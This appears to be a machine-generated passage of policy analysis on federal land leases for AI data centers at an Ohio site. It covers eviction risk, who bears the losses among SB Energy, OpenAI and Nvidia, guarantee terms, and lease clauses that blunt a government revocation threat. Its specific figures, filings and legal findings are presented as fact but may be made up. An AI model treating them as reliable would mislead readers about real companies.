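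Buying out a data center lease would cost far more once the data center was running. The first nine wind lease areas cost about $300 million each, and the companies had not built wind farms on them. Buying out the developer in the example could cost more than $20 billion. A buyout is cheapest before construction, and nobody has yet built a data center on the federal parcel in Ohio.

If the Department of Energy paid SB Energy's affiliate to surrender the head lease there, OpenAI would probably keep its building, because under ordinary property law a tenant cannot end a sublease by voluntarily giving up its own lease. The department would also have to pay OpenAI to leave or become its landlord.

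A victory for the states would not fully protect data center tenants. It would make it harder for an agency to settle a claim with little basis, but a tenant the government had wrongly evicted would have a real claim. The fund could still pay that claim, leaving the Treasury to bear the cost instead of the agency.

### Who would lose at PORTS-Pike

SB Energy and its lenders have the most to lose from an eviction on the federal parcel. Quartr's *SB Energy (SBE) investor relations material* (2026), an automated summary of the company's November filing, lists $4.6 billion of gross debt and about $1 billion of unrestricted cash at the end of September. It also lists about $173 billion of planned spending on data centers with 8.8 gigawatts of capacity. At that average cost per gigawatt, a 472-megawatt building would cost about $9.3 billion without its chips, about nine times the company's unrestricted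 cash.

SB Energy's planned stock-market listing would raise more money, but The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO* reports that the company may wait until next year. A threat to the federal lease before the listing could make the shares harder to sell, even if the government never carried it out.

Nvidia's guarantee for the first nine buildings is capped at $105 billion, an average of $11.7 billion per building, although the actual amounts vary over time. If OpenAI fails to pay, Nvidia generally covers the gap between a guaranteed value and whatever SB Energy recovers by selling or reletting the building. If the guaranteed value were $10 billion and a new lease recovered $7 billion, Nvidia would pay $3 billion, which OpenAI has agreed to reimburse.

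Losing the Department of Energy lease would probably not trigger the guarantee by itself. Nvidia (2026) attached the standard form of guaranty to its quarterly report in August. Under that form, two things must happen before Nvidia owes SB Energy for its losses:

1. OpenAI's leasing affiliate becomes insolvent or fails to pay.
2. SB Energy's leasing company has the right to end the lease because of this and actually intends to do so.

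If the department validly ended the head lease and had made no non-disturbance promise to let OpenAI stay, OpenAI's sublease would end too. Under ordinary property law, a tenant generally stops owing rent when someone with a better right to the property evicts the tenant. OpenAI would not have missed a payment, so Nvidia would probably owe nothing under its guarantee. The guarantee also ends automatically if OpenAI terminates its lease as the lease allows. SB Energy and its lenders would bear the loss, with little to sell or relet.

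An unlawful eviction, based on an invalid termination, might leave OpenAI's lease in force. OpenAI might then still owe rent on a building it could not enter. If it stopped paying, SB Energy could try to collect under the guarantee.

| Event on the federal parcel | OpenAI's rent | Nvidia's guarantee | Who probably bears the first loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department validly ends the head lease | Probably stops | Probably not triggered | SB Energy and its lenders |
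| Department locks OpenAI out unlawfully | May continue | Could apply if OpenAI stops paying | OpenAI, or Nvidia if OpenAI does not pay |
| Government occupies the building for six months | Probably continues | Could apply if OpenAI stops paying | OpenAI, until the government compensates it |
| Department harasses the site | Continues | Not triggered | Mostly OpenAI |

OpenAI's leases could change these results, but their terms on eviction and condemnation are unconfirmed. The published parts of Nvidia's form don't mention a Department of Energy lease, but Nvidia withheld some provisions as confidential, including three of the nine events that end the guarantee. The withheld events could include the loss of the head lease.

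SB Energy's lenders may have little protection from Nvidia during construction, when much of their money is already spent. Each building's guarantee generally takes effect only when its lease begins, and Nvidia expects to complete the first phase in its 2029 fiscal year, which starts in early 2028. The form mentions a payment for terminations before a building is ready, but the formula is confidential.

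In its registration statement, SB Energy tells investors that it is "substantially dependent on OpenAI", according to SiliconANGLE's *SoftBank’s SB Energy AI infrastructure unit files to go public* (2026). Latitude Media (2026) reports that the company also lists slow deliveries of power equipment, local opposition and the possibility that projects are never completed as risks. It is unconfirmed whether the statement also mentions the risk of losing the federal lease.

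OpenAI and Nvidia could lose money as investors too. OpenAI holds warrants to buy SB Energy shares, and Nvidia plans to invest $3 billion, according to Quartr. Nvidia would also lose a building that must use its chips for 20 years.

Local governments have a smaller stake. Under Pike County's nonbinding term sheet, the county, schools and other local bodies would share about $5.4 million a year for 15 years for each operating building. Losing one building at the start could cost them about $81 million.

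### Terms that make the threat weaker

Tenants and lenders try to change what the government would gain or lose by acting. Removing the revocation clause helps them most. If the government insists on keeping the clause, requiring it to pay on revocation has a similar effect. In the example, a $10 billion payment would raise the gain needed for a believable eviction threat from $7.2 billion to $17.2 billion, but an agency could rarely promise that much lawfully.

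A long notice period helps the developer even if it costs the government nothing. A developer with two years to leave could finish its training runs, order its next chips for another site and move its existing ones gradually. It would still lose the buildings, but the government could no longer threaten it with a sudden shutdown.

Other lease terms can guard against harassment by limiting routine inspections, setting deadlines for approvals and guaranteeing that staff can enter unless there is a specific security reason to exclude them. The tenant could then prove a breach if approvals were late or staff were shut out without such a reason.

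The tenant can also ask for a clause that keeps the lease in force until a court decides whether there was a default. New York courts can pause a commercial tenant's cure period during such a dispute with an order called a Yellowstone injunction. If a federal lease had a clause with a similar effect, an agency that retook the building before the court ruled would clearly be breaking the lease, though a judge might still be unable to keep the tenant on the site.

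Cure rights for lenders and a non-disturbance promise for a subtenant also bring in companies with their own lawyers and reasons to oppose an eviction. A non-disturbance promise gives limited protection if it comes from the wrong party. Nvidia's form, for example, requires lenders with a claim on the building to respect Nvidia's rights, but the government owns the land and is not one of those lenders.

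The same form makes it harder to pressure OpenAI into changing its lease. SB Energy and OpenAI need Nvidia's written consent to amend it, and Nvidia is not liable for new terms it did not consent to. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain from being unable to concede. If the department demanded that the lease include a right to take over the cluster, OpenAI could truthfully say that it could not agree alone.

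A tenant's strongest protection may be to put most of its computing off federal land. SB Energy plans to put most of its Ohio buildings on private land, though not necessarily for this reason. A tenant cannot do this within a military base, so it has to rely more on its lease there.

### The case for keeping the threat

The government has good reasons to want some power to remove a tenant. Over a 50-year lease, technology and the threats to a base will change many times. If a foreign intelligence service got inside a cluster next to a military site, the government would not want to wait 45 days for the tenant to cure a default. It might also need to act against a developer that kept running a dangerous model, and the emergency statutes are poorly suited to computing.

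A believable threat also matters for bargaining, because without one a developer with a long lease could ignore reasonable requests, such as for better physical security, unless the lease already required them. A public landlord that provides cheap land and quick permits can fairly expect some continuing influence.

But an unrestricted right to revoke would also help officials who wanted to punish a developer for its policies, as a judge found they had in Anthropic's case. It would raise borrowing costs too. At the 1 percent annual risk assumed earlier, the extra interest on a $10 billion loan is about $107 million in the first year. Waiving all of the $12 million ground rent in the earlier example would not cover that.

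A power to suspend operations briefly would deal with many of the same emergencies. The lease could, for example, let a senior official shut down the cluster for up to ten days a year after making a written finding of a specific security threat, and require the government to pay for any longer closure. Losing the 560,000 chips for ten days would cost the developer about $400 million in computing, compared with $25.1 billion for revocation without payment. The government could still respond to an intrusion the same day, but an official who wanted to force the developer to change its policies would have much less leverage.
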